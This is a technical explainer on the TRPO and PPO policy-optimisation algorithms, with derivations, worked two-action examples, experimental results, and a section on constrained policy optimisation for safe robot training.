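# TRPO, PPO and DPO: how three policy-optimisation algorithms work and what they train

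## Policies, rewards and the problem of step size

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are algorithms for training a policy, the rule by which a robot, a game-playing program or a language model chooses what to do next. Schulman, Levine and colleagues introduced TRPO in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) and used it to train simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues proposed PPO, a simpler method with much the same aim, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO became a standard way of training language models from human judgements, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO as a lighter substitute for this purpose in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

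TRPO and PPO belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards for its own actions. A batch of experience indicates which way to change the agent's policy but doesn't reliably show how far to change it, and both methods address this problem.

### States, actions and advantages

At each step t of a reinforcement-learning problem, the agent is in a state sₜ, such as the joint angles of a robot or the text in a language model's context. It takes an action aₜ (a motor command, or the next fragment of text), receives a reward rₜ, which is a single number, and moves to a new state. The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. It is usually a neural network, and training changes its parameters, written θ in the formulas below. Running the policy produces a sequence of states, actions and rewards called a rollout.

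What the agent should maximise is the reward that accumulates over time. The return from step t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Language-model training normally sets γ to 1, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, because the object of interest there is the whole answer and not its separate words.

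Three further quantities describe how good a state or an action is under a given policy:

- The value function, V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s], is the average return from state s onwards.
- The action value, Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a], is the average return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy.
- The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better action a is than the policy's average action in the same state.

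V is unknown, so most implementations train a second network, the critic, to estimate it. One estimate of the advantage is then Gₜ − V(sₜ), the return that followed minus the return the critic predicted. A quicker estimate, rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), uses only one step of the rollout. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off: full returns are right on average but vary a lot between rollouts, while the one-step estimate varies less but inherits the critic's errors.

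### The policy gradient

Let J(θ) be the expected total reward of a rollout, with γ = 1 to keep the formulas short. The straightforward way to increase J is gradient ascent, which moves the parameters θ in the direction that increases J fastest, the gradient ∇J(θ). The update is θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where α is the step size, or learning rate.

Computing ∇J takes some care. J is a sum over every possible rollout τ, each weighted by its probability p(τ), so that J = Σ p(τ)R(τ), where R(τ) is the rollout's total reward. Differentiating gives Σ R(τ)∇p(τ). There are far too many rollouts to add up, and because the sum is no longer an average over rollouts, sampling cannot estimate it either. The identity ∇p = p∇log p turns it back into an average:

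∇J = Σ p(τ)R(τ)∇log p(τ) = E[R(τ)∇log p(τ)]

The probability of a rollout is a product of the starting state's probability, the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each change of state. The logarithm makes that product a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on θ. The rest drop out, so the agent needs no model of how its environment works:

∇J = E[R(τ) Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

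Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. It is correct on average and very noisy, and two changes make it less so without altering the average. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so Gₜ can replace R(τ). One can also subtract from Gₜ any baseline that depends only on the state, because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1 and the average of ∇log π is therefore zero. With V(s) as the baseline, the result is the form on which TRPO and PPO build:

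∇J = E[Σ A(sₜ, aₜ)∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

The term ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes the sampled action more likely. The advantage sets the sign and size of the update, so better-than-average actions become more probable and worse-than-average ones become less probable.

### An example with two actions

A simple example problem has one state and two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives a reward of 0, and the episode ends after either action. The policy has one parameter, a logit θ, and chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The logit starts at 0, so p starts at 0.5.

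The policy's average reward is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The derivative of log π with respect to the logit is 1 − p = 0.5 for A and −p = −0.5 for B. Each action is chosen half the time, so the gradient is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (−0.5 × −0.5) = 0.25. Here J equals p, and its slope with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is also 0.25 at the start.

A step of size 1 moves the logit to 0.25 and A's probability to 0.56, while a step of size 40 moves them to 10 and about 0.99995. After the larger step, the agent tries B about once in 22,000 attempts. The gradient is the slope at one point, so it approximates the change in average reward well only near that point. Extrapolating it in a straight line over the larger step predicts an average reward of 3, although the maximum is 1.

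The huge step does no harm here because A really is better. But suppose the rewards were noisy and the first batch made B look better, reversing the estimated advantages. A step of size 1 would lower A's probability to 0.44, and the next batch would probably correct the error. A step of size 40 would lower it to 0.000045. The slope p(1 − p) would then also be about 0.000045, so even if the true advantages were known exactly, the next step of size 40 would move the logit by only 0.002. Recovery would take roughly 550 steps of size 40. It would start even more slowly with sampled data, because more than 99% of batches of 100 actions would contain no A.

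The choice of baseline also affects where a large step takes the policy. Suppose actions A and B give rewards of 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 0, which leaves the advantages unchanged, and the agent samples B once. If the update is weighted by B's advantage, −0.5, a step of size 40 moves the logit to +10, towards A. If it is weighted by the raw reward, 1, the same step moves the logit to −20, towards the worse action, simply because the agent sampled it. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls this committal behaviour. In its experiments with three actions and noiseless rewards, policies trained with too low a baseline quickly became almost deterministic, sometimes settling on an inferior action.

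### Why the data go stale

The policy gradient is an average over rollouts from the current policy. Each update changes the policy, so strictly speaking the agent should then discard its data and collect more. This takes a lot of computation when each batch requires running a simulator or generating thousands of answers, so it is tempting to take several steps on the same batch.

If every step in the two-action example reuses the original batch, half A and half B with advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, the estimated gradient is 0.25(1 − p) + 0.25p, which equals 0.25 for any p. The true slope, however, shrinks as the policy approaches certainty. Forty steps of size 1 on the old batch therefore end where the single step of size 40 did, at 0.99995. Forty steps with a fresh gradient each time would have reached about 0.97, with B still tried once every 35 attempts or so. Schulman and colleagues report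 in the PPO paper that repeated steps on one batch often lead to "destructively large policy updates" in practice.

Reweighting the old samples corrects part of the mismatch. If the old policy chose A half the time and the new one would choose it 90% of the time, each old sample of A should count 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times and each sample of B 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. These weights are probability ratios, the new policy's probability of a sampled action divided by the old policy's. The average of ratio times advantage over the old batch is the surrogate objective, which both TRPO and PPO use as a stand-in for the new policy's performance. The surrogate is unreliable when the ratios are large. If the old policy chose A with probability 0.000045 and the new one would choose it half the time, each sample of A would count about 11,000 times, and most batches would contain no samples of A.

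The ratios also don't account for the new policy visiting different states, which cannot happen in a problem with only one state. A walking robot that learns to lean further forward will reach postures that appear nowhere in the old batch, and reweighting the old actions gives no information about them. Schulman and colleagues point out in the TRPO paper that the surrogate has the same value and slope as true performance at the old policy, so a small enough step that improves one improves the other, but this does not determine how small the step must be.

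### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The size of a step in θ is a poor measure of change, since a move of one unit in the logit can matter a great deal near 0 and hardly at all near 10. It makes more sense to compare the action probabilities themselves, and there are two standard ways of doing so. For distributions p and q over the same actions, total variation is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

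or the amount of probability that has moved from some actions to others. It runs from 0 to 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

the average, over actions drawn from p, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. The square of the total variation is never larger than the KL divergence, a fact on which the theory behind TRPO relies.

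For the two-action policy starting at 0.5, with natural logarithms, one exact gradient step has these effects:

| Step size | New probability of A | Total variation | KL(old ‖ new) | Slope at the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.562 | 0.062 | 0.008 | 0.246 |
| 4 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.197 |
| 20 | 0.9933 | 0.493 | 1.81 | 0.0066 |
| 40 | 0.99995 | 0.49995 | 4.31 | 0.000045 |

Between the last two rows, total variation hardly changes, while the KL divergence more than doubles. The KL divergence keeps growing as the new policy's probability for an action that the old one used approaches zero, which is what makes a large step dangerous. For comparison, the first PPO update on a simulated hopping robot in the 2017 paper produced a KL divergence of about 0.02.

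KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Moving from 0.5 to 0.9 gives KL(old ‖ new) = 0.51 but KL(new ‖ old) = 0.37. TRPO puts the old policy first, whereas the new policy comes first in the penalty that keeps a language model near its reference policy, a frozen copy from before this stage of training.

### How often large steps lock in mistakes

Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, studied the plain policy gradient with two actions, noisy rewards and one update per reward. They found a threshold for the step size close to the gap between the two actions' average rewards. With a step size below the threshold, the total reward lost through wrong choices grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but with a larger one, on some problems, the loss grows as a power of that number. This makes the step size hard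 to choose in advance, because the gap is one of the things the agent has to learn.

Baudry and colleagues ran an experiment with rewards of +1 or −1, averaging 0.1 for one action and 0 for the other. At each step size, they ran 10,000 trials of 20,000 rounds and counted the trials that did worse than choosing at random. The share was 0.06% with a step size of half the gap between the two averages, 0.5% at the gap itself, 3.6% at twice the gap and 15.5% at five times the gap. At five times the gap, the share had been 19.9% after 5,000 rounds, so few of the failing trials seem to have recovered in the remaining 15,000.

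The problem gets worse with more actions. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, analysed a continuous-time approximation with one best action, one close rival and a number of bad actions. The policy soon drops the bad actions, but in the process it effectively picks one of the two good ones at random, unless the step size is as small as the square of the gap between them. However, smaller steps weaken the guarantee in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026), which covers the ordinary step-by-step algorithm and allows for losses in inverse proportion to the step size.

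A policy that locks in a worse action may still recover. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Small steps no more*, proved that when no two actions have the same expected reward, the plain policy gradient converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant step size. The slope shrinks as the policy nears certainty, which slows recovery but also keeps the policy from completely abandoning the other actions. The theorem gives no useful limit on how long recovery takes, so a finite training run may end before it happens. Natural policy gradient, a close relative of TRPO, lacks this guarantee and can settle permanently on a worse action if it uses a constant step size and sampled data.

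Larger tasks add a feedback loop, because each update produces the policy that collects the next batch of data. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes how a policy that starts behaving poorly then trains on the results. *Cliff Diving* (2022) looked for points in training where reward falls sharply along the gradient direction. At those points, a step of A2C, a plain policy gradient with a critic, consistently lowered reward, while PPO was less affected. The experiment did not show which part of PPO made the difference. In the PPO paper, maximising the surrogate with no limit on how far the policy could move gave an average score of −0.39 over seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where an untrained random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average is negative because of one task, a running "half cheetah".

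TRPO limits each update by choosing the policy that scores best on the surrogate objective among those within a fixed average KL divergence of the old policy. PPO drops this explicit constraint and instead clips the probability ratio, which removes the incentive to move the ratio beyond a set range. DPO trains the policy directly on a fixed collection of paired answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better, using a loss that balances fitting these comparisons against staying close to the reference policy.

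## TRPO: a bound on improvement turned into a constrained step

TRPO starts from an exact formula for the difference in performance between two policies. The formula requires data from the new policy, which the agent doesn't have before it updates. Schulman and colleagues used the surrogate objective instead, proved a bound on its error, and loosened the resulting algorithm until its steps were large enough to be useful.

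### The performance-difference identity

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for any two policies

J(new) = J(old) + E[Σ γᵗ A_old(sₜ, aₜ)]

where J is now the expected discounted return, A_old is the advantage under the old policy, and the average runs over rollouts of the new policy. The proof is short. On average, A_old(sₜ, aₜ) equals rₜ + γV_old(sₜ₊₁) − V_old(sₜ). In the discounted sum the value terms cancel in pairs until only −V_old(s₀) is left, so the sum is the new policy's return minus the old policy's.

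Grouping the terms by state gives

J(new) = J(old) + Σ ρ_new(s) Σ π_new(a | s) A_old(s, a)

where the outer sum runs over states, the inner one over actions, and ρ_new(s) is the discounted number of visits the new policy is expected to make to state s. If the new policy's average advantage is zero or more in every state, it cannot be worse than the old one. With estimated advantages and a neural network, though, some states will almost always come out negative. The result then depends on how often the new policy visits them, which the old batch doesn't reveal.

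The surrogate, L(new), is the same expression with ρ_old in place of ρ_new. Apart from constants, it is the average, introduced earlier, of the probability ratio times the advantage.

A two-step problem shows the size of the error. Suppose a robot can lean forward or stay upright at each of two steps. Leaning exactly once earns a reward of 1. Leaning twice makes it fall and earns 0, as does never leaning. With γ = 1 and a policy that leans with probability 0.25 at each step, the average reward is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. If the probability rises to 0.25 + x, then

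- the surrogate is 0.375 + x
- the true average reward is 0.375 + x − 2x².

At x = 0.05, the surrogate is 0.425 and the true average is 0.42. At x = 0.75, where the robot always leans, the surrogate is 1.125 and the true average is 0. The old policy was rarely in the "already leaned" state, so the surrogate gives little weight to the harm of leaning there again.

### The bound and its proof

In this example x is also the total variation between the old and new policies, and the error grows with its square. Theorem 1 of the TRPO paper establishes that this holds in general. Let D be the largest total variation between the two policies in any state, and A_max the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Then

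J(new) ≥ L(new) − C·D², with C = 4·A_max·γ/(1 − γ)²

The proof runs both policies on the same random numbers, a technique called coupling. Two distributions with total variation D can share their randomness so that they pick the same action with probability 1 − D. The two rollouts are therefore identical until the policies first pick different actions, and up to that point the surrogate uses the right states. The surrogate is wrong only if the policies differ twice, first at an earlier step, which sends the rollouts to different states, and then in the current state. The chance of an earlier difference by step t is at most about tD, and the new policy's average advantage in any state is at most 2D·A_max, because the old policy's average advantage is zero. Multiplying these two bounds gives the D², and summing the discounted errors over all steps gives the (1 − γ)² in the denominator.

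Since the square of the total variation never exceeds the KL divergence, the bound also holds with KL_max, the largest KL divergence in any state, in place of D². This suggests choosing, at each update, the policy that maximises L(new) − C·KL_max. That expression equals J(old) for the old policy, so its maximum is at least J(old). The new policy's true performance is at least that maximum, so if the advantages are exact, performance never falls from one update to the next.

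Kakade and Langford had proved a similar bound for a narrower kind of update. Their method, conservative policy iteration, produces a mixture that follows a greedier policy with a small probability at each step and the old policy otherwise. Schulman and colleagues considered these mixtures unwieldy in practice, and their theorem covers any stochastic policy, including a neural network whose parameters have all changed.

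An algorithm that is guaranteed not to make a policy worse may still fail to improve it. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A policy that chooses actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero.

### Why the guaranteed version is too slow

With A_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is 4 × 0.99/0.01² = 39,600. If the two-action example repeats forever, with rewards of 2 for A and 0 for B, the advantages are +1 and −1. Raising A's probability from 0.5 to 0.5 + x adds 2x to the average reward per step, or 200x to the discounted return. The KL divergence is about 2x², so the penalty is 79,200x². The gain minus the penalty is largest at x = 0.0013, so the guaranteed update moves A's probability from 0.5 to 0.5013.

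The surrogate has no error in this problem because actions never affect the next state. But C depends only on A_max and γ, so it has to be large enough for the bound to hold in the worst environment with those values.

### From the theorem to a usable objective

TRPO departs from the guaranteed algorithm in three ways, and each gives something up.

**A limit replaces the penalty.** A smaller penalty coefficient would permit larger steps, but Schulman and colleagues explain in the PPO paper that one value rarely suits different problems, or even different stages of training on the same problem. TRPO instead maximises the surrogate subject to a fixed limit, δ, on the KL divergence. This loses the guarantee of steady improvement, because any policy change within δ is allowed, even if it gains less on the surrogate than the error could take away, which the penalty would have prevented.

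*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows that a step of this kind can lower the return by at most √(2δ)·γ·Ā/(1 − γ)², where Ā is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and Ā = 0.1, the bound is 140. This is uninformative if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the discounted return then cannot exceed 100.

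**TRPO limits the average KL divergence over the states in the batch, not the maximum**, because a separate limit for every state would be impractical to enforce. This gives up protection in rarely visited states. In a state that accounts for 0.1% of the batch, the KL divergence could reach 10 without pushing the average above 0.01. An action that the old policy always took in that state could then have a probability of only about 0.000045 under the new policy. The bound of Achiam and colleagues uses the average divergence, which gives the substitution some theoretical support that it lacked in 2015.

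**TRPO estimates advantages from samples.** An update can therefore raise the estimated surrogate while lowering the true one. To guard against this, conservative policy iteration collects enough samples to estimate the proposed policy's average advantage to a set accuracy, and stops when the estimate is too small. TRPO has no such test, so sampling error alone can make an update harmful.

The problem TRPO solves at each update is therefore

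maximise E[(π_new(a | s)/π_old(a | s))·A_old(s, a)] subject to E[KL(π_old ‖ π_new)] ≤ δ

with both averages taken over the old policy's data. In his survey *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ivanov (2019) concludes that the procedure only resembles the one with the guarantee. The case for it rests mainly on experiments, in which Schulman and colleagues found that performance tended to rise steadily anyway.

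### Computing the update

TRPO starts each update by collecting data with the old policy. The 2015 paper describes two ways to do this. The single-path method runs ordinary rollouts and uses the return after each action as an estimate of that action's value. The vine method picks some of the states the rollouts reached, resets the simulator to each one and tries several actions from there, reusing the same random numbers so that the actions are easier to compare. The vine method gives much less noisy advantage estimates, but it needs more simulation and generally can't be used on a physical robot, which can't be reset to an arbitrary state.

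The rest of the update has five steps.

1. **Gradient.** Compute g, the gradient of the surrogate at the old policy. It equals the ordinary policy gradient.
2. **Fisher matrix.** Approximate the average KL divergence of a parameter change Δ by ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F, the Fisher information matrix, holds the second derivatives of the KL divergence. There is no lower-order term, because the KL divergence and its slope are both zero at the old policy.
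3. **Direction.** Maximising gᵀΔ while holding ½ΔᵀFΔ at δ gives a step in the direction v = F⁻¹g. This shortens the step along directions in which a small parameter change alters the action probabilities a lot, and lengthens it along the others.
4. **Length.** Multiply v by √(2δ/(vᵀFv)), so that the approximate KL divergence is exactly δ.
5. **Line search.** Check the proposed policy on the actual surrogate and the actual KL divergence. If the surrogate hasn't improved or the divergence exceeds δ, shorten the step by a constant factor and try again.

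The third step takes the most computation. For a network with n parameters, F has n² entries, and Ivanov notes that the computation needed to invert it grows with n³. The Atari network in the 2015 paper had only 33,500 parameters, but F would still have had about 1.1 billion entries. TRPO avoids building F by using the conjugate gradient method, which solves Fv = g approximately by improving a guess repeatedly. Each iteration requires only the product of F with a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Ten iterations were enough in the 2015 experiments. Schulman and colleagues also calculated that estimating F from 10% of the batch would reduce the total computation for these products to roughly that of one additional gradient.

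In the original two-action example, both g and F are 0.25 at the start, so v = 1. With δ = 0.01, the step length is √(0.02/0.25) = 0.283. The logit moves from 0 to 0.283 and A's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.570. The true KL divergence is 0.00997, just under the limit, and the surrogate has improved, so the line search accepts the step without shrinking it.

The size of the rewards does not affect the update. Multiplying them by 100 makes g and v 100 times larger, but the fourth step scales v back to the same length. If a noisy first batch reversed the advantages, A's probability would fall to 0.430, and the next batch could easily correct the error. In the same situation, the plain gradient with a step size of 40 reduced A's probability to 0.000045.

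The line search matters more when the policy is nearly certain. Suppose A's probability has fallen to 0.000045, a logit of −10. F is then also about 0.000045, and the fourth step gives a length of 21, which would take the logit to +11. The quadratic approximation gives a KL divergence of 0.01 for this step, but the true value is about 11. If every retry halves the step, the line search rejects lengths of 21 and 10.5 and accepts 5.25, at a KL divergence of 0.008. A's probability rises to 0.0086, almost 200 times its previous value, whereas a plain gradient step of size 40 would move the logit by only 0.002. These figures assume an exact gradient. If a batch contained no samples of A, nothing in it would move TRPO towards A, even with the line search. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

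### Relation to the natural policy gradient

Kakade had already proposed F⁻¹g in *A Natural Policy Gradient* (2002) as the direction of steepest ascent when distance is measured by change in the action probabilities rather than in the parameters.

Kakade's experiments showed how much the direction can matter. In a problem with two states, the plain gradient stayed for a long time on a plateau at half the best possible reward, because the policy had almost stopped visiting the better state, whose share of visits fell from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁷. The natural gradient reached the best policy about 10⁷ times sooner. It also learned Tetris far faster, though the plain gradient eventually caught up on a smaller board.

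The natural policy gradient normally multiplies F⁻¹g by a fixed step size. TRPO recalculates the step size at every update to reach the KL limit, then checks the result. Kakade had already pointed out that a line search could guarantee improvement, so TRPO mainly contributes the KL limit and a way to make the computation practical for larger networks.

### The 2015 experiments

Schulman and colleagues first tested TRPO on three simulated two-dimensional robots: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a walker. The reward was forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, plus a bonus for the hopper and walker while they stayed upright. The policies were small neural networks with 364, 4,806 and 8,206 parameters, respectively. Every policy was trained for 200 updates with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. Each update used 50,000 simulation steps for the swimmer and a million for each of the other two, so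 the walker's policy trained on 200 million steps in total.

Averaged over five runs, both versions of TRPO learned all three gaits and reached the best scores. The natural policy gradient did well on the swimmer and on a simple pole-balancing task, but it never learned to move the hopper or walker forward, even with the best of a range of step sizes. Its update direction is essentially the same as TRPO's, so this is good evidence for setting the step size by KL divergence. Two gradient-free search methods did poorly on the larger problems. A version of TRPO that limited the maximum KL divergence was feasible only on pole balancing, where it learned somewhat more slowly than the average-KL version.

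They also trained policies on seven Atari games from screen images. The network had 33,500 parameters, and 500 updates took about 30 hours on a 16-core computer. The table compares the scores with those of an expert human player and of deep Q-learning, an earlier method that learns action values instead of a policy.

| Game | Human | Deep Q-learning | TRPO, single path | TRPO, vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
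| Beam Rider | 7,456 | 4,092 | 1,425 | 860 |
| Breakout | 31 | 168 | 10.8 | 34.2 |
| Enduro | 368 | 470 | 535 | 431 |
| Pong | −3 | 20 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Q*bert | 18,900 | 1,952 | 1,974 | 7,733 |
| Seaquest | 28,010 | 1,705 | 1,909 | 788 |
| Space Invaders | 3,690 | 581 | 568 | 450 |

Single-path TRPO beat deep Q-learning on four of the seven Atari games, although the margin on Q*bert was tiny, and vine TRPO beat it on two. A third method, which trained a network to imitate a planner with access to the game simulator, scored higher than TRPO on all seven. Each TRPO score comes from a single run, and the paper reports that results varied substantially between runs, so the smaller differences are little evidence of which method is better. The Atari results mainly show that the method used to train simulated robots to walk could also learn from images without being redesigned, not that it was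 the best choice for games.

### Adding limits on cost

A robot in a factory should do its job without hitting people or damaging equipment. One way to train it is to reduce the reward after every unsafe event, but the size of this penalty is hard to choose. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO; Achiam et al., 2017) instead defines a separate cost, such as 1 for every step in an unsafe state, and limits the expected discounted total of that cost to at most d.

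CPO adds to TRPO's update the condition that the old policy's expected cost, plus a surrogate estimate of the change in cost, must not exceed a limit d. The algorithm approximates both this condition and the reward linearly, then solves for the best step within the cost and KL limits. If no step satisfies both limits, the update leaves out the reward and takes the step that reduces the cost fastest. A line search follows in either case.

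The guarantee is that when an update satisfies both conditions, the new policy's true expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ)·γ·Ā_C/(1 − γ)²

where Ā_C is the counterpart of Ā for costs. The extra term is the same as in the bound on lost reward, and it has the same weakness. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and Ā_C = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140, while an agent that spent every step in an unsafe state would have a discounted cost of only 100. The guarantee also concerns the average over rollouts, so an individual rollout may go well over the limit, and it assumes that the algorithm solves the constrained problem exactly.

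In practice CPO did much better than this bound guarantees. Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid to run in a circle while staying inside a zone narrower than the circle. They also trained the first two to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept costs close to the limit in every task. A competing method that gradually adjusted the penalty during training usually met the limit by the end but often exceeded it along the way. Results with a fixed penalty depended heavily on its size. For the ant running in a circle, a penalty weight of 1 produced a policy that largely ignored the cost, and a weight of 5 produced one that never learned to earn any reward. For most of the tasks, they gave CPO a safety margin by adding the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state to the cost. Without this margin, CPO came close to meeting the limit but exceeded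 it more.

Later results are mixed. In a simulated task of moving an object, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023) found that CPO produced fewer violations than TRPO, whether or not TRPO's reward included a penalty, but learned more slowly. CPO failed to meet the cost limit in all four tasks in *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), which attributes the failures to approximation errors. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that CPO failed to converge within a million steps in four simple environments, even after the researchers loosened the cost limit. In two others, it converged slowly to a policy roughly within the limit. It seems safest to treat CPO as a way to reduce violations during training, and to add another safeguard where a single violation would be serious.

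### Practical limits of TRPO

TRPO's updates take a lot of computation and are awkward to implement. Each one requires a conjugate gradient solver, a line search and products with the Fisher matrix, in addition to an ordinary gradient. According to Ivanov, estimating the Fisher matrix accurately takes much larger batches than a plain policy gradient with a critic. However, TRPO needs relatively few updates.

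TRPO also restricts the design of the network. The PPO paper describes TRPO as incompatible with dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network on each pass. Under dropout, the same parameters give different action probabilities on different passes, so a measured KL divergence includes random noise as well as the effect of the update.

The same paper also describes TRPO as incompatible with networks in which the policy and the value function share parameters. Sharing is useful when both have to interpret the same images or text, because one set of layers can serve both. But TRPO's step is designed only for the policy's surrogate objective. Any separate step that improves the value function's predictions also changes the shared layers, which changes the policy without enforcing the KL limit. PPO avoids these problems by replacing the constraint with a clipped objective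 that ordinary gradient steps can maximise.

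## PPO: the clipped objective and its training loop

PPO starts from TRPO's surrogate objective but drops the constraint, the Fisher matrix and the line search. It takes ordinary gradient steps on a modified surrogate, in which a sample's contribution becomes constant once its ratio has risen far enough if the advantage is positive, or fallen far enough if it is negative. Moving the ratio further in that direction then doesn't increase the objective.

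### The clipped objective

Let w be the probability ratio π_new(a | s)/π_old(a | s), which equals 1 before the first gradient step. PPO maximises

L_clip = E[min(w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)]

where A is the estimated advantage. The clip function leaves w alone inside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and replaces it with the nearer end of the range outside it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual values of ε. With ε = 0.2, there are six cases:

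| Advantage | Ratio w | Term the minimum selects | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below 0.8 | w·A | Raises the action's probability |
| Positive | 0.8 to 1.2 | Both are equal | Raises the action's probability |
| Positive | Above 1.2 | 1.2·A, a constant | None |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | 0.8·A, a constant | None |
| Negative | 0.8 to 1.2 | Both are equal | Lowers the action's probability |
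| Negative | Above 1.2 | w·A | Lowers the action's probability |

Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, express this as a single condition: a sample contributes a gradient if |w − 1| ≤ ε or (w − 1)·A ≤ 0. The second part covers samples whose ratio has fallen below 1 when the advantage is positive, or risen above 1 when it is negative. It applies only because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms.

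Suppose an action with an advantage of 0.5 has become less likely, so that its ratio is 0.6. The unclipped term is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the clipped term is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the objective used only the clipped term, this sample would provide no gradient to raise the action's probability again. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) identifies this as the problem that the minimum solves. The minimum is 0.3, which still depends on the ratio, so the gradient pushes the probability back up.

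Ratios can easily move the wrong way because the policy uses the same network for every state. A step that makes an action more likely in one state may make a good action less likely in another. Each step also uses only part of the batch, so it may undo progress on samples it doesn't include.

The minimum also ensures that the clipped objective never exceeds the unclipped surrogate, so Schulman and colleagues call it a pessimistic bound in the PPO paper. But the surrogate can itself overestimate true performance, as in the example of the robot that falls if it leans twice, so this bound alone does not guarantee that an update improves the policy. However, Tan and colleagues point out that the clipped objective fits a general framework called mirror learning, which guarantees steady improvement and convergence.

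The objective has no lower bound when an action with a negative advantage becomes much more likely. At a ratio of 10, the sample's term is ten times its advantage, and its gradient is also scaled up by the ratio. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) points out that this is the only combination of advantage sign and direction of movement that the minimum leaves unbounded. The large gradient is useful when the advantage estimate is accurate, but one bad estimate can dominate the update.

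### The two-action example with clipping

In the two-action example, the old policy chooses A and B equally often, and their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If the new probability of A is p, the ratios are 2p for A and 2(1 − p) for B, and the unclipped surrogate is p − 0.5. With ε = 0.2, A's term becomes constant when 2p reaches 1.2, and B's when 2(1 − p) falls to 0.8. Both happen at p = 0.6, where the KL divergence from the old policy is about 0.020. The clipped objective rises to 0.1 at p = 0.6 and stays there for larger p.

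Gradient steps of size 1 take p from 0.5 to 0.562 and then to 0.621. The second step takes p slightly past 0.6, where the gradient is zero, so p stays at 0.621 during any further passes through the batch. Without clipping, p would continue towards 1.

Clipping fails to limit a step of size 40. All ratios are 1 at the start, so clipping has no effect on the first step, which takes p to 0.99995, as the plain policy gradient did. The objective has the same value there as at p = 0.6, and its gradient is zero, so further steps on this objective leave p unchanged. Clipping therefore works only if the learning rate is low enough to keep each gradient step small compared with the clipping range.

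It is also a coincidence that both actions reach their limits together. If the old policy chose A only 10% of the time, A's samples would stop contributing at p = 0.12, but B's would keep lowering B's probability until it had fallen by a fifth, from 0.9 to 0.72. By then A's probability would be 0.28 and its ratio 2.8, far outside the range. The KL divergence would be 0.098, almost five times as large as in the 50–50 case with the same ε. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, describes clipping as a limit on the incentive to change the policy, not on the ratio or the KL divergence.

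### The version with a KL penalty

The PPO paper also proposes a version closer to the theory behind TRPO. It maximises

E[w·A − κ·KL(π_old ‖ π_new)]

where the coefficient κ sets the price of moving away from the old policy. (The penalty used in training language models compares the policy with a fixed reference policy instead.) With γ = 0.99 and advantages of at most 1, TRPO's improvement bound would require κ to be about 400 on this scale, which would make the steps tiny. PPO instead adjusts κ to keep the divergence near a chosen target. After each update, it measures the average KL divergence, d, and then

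- halves κ if d is less than the target divided by 1.5
- doubles κ if d is more than 1.5 times the target
- otherwise leaves κ unchanged.

The new value applies from the next update. In the two-action example, the penalised objective with κ = 1 is highest at p = 0.71, where the KL divergence is 0.094. If the target is 0.01, this is much too large, so κ doubles. Starting again from 0.5, κ = 2 would lead to p = 0.62 and κ = 4 to p = 0.56. At p = 0.56 the divergence is 0.008, close enough to the target for κ to stay at 4.

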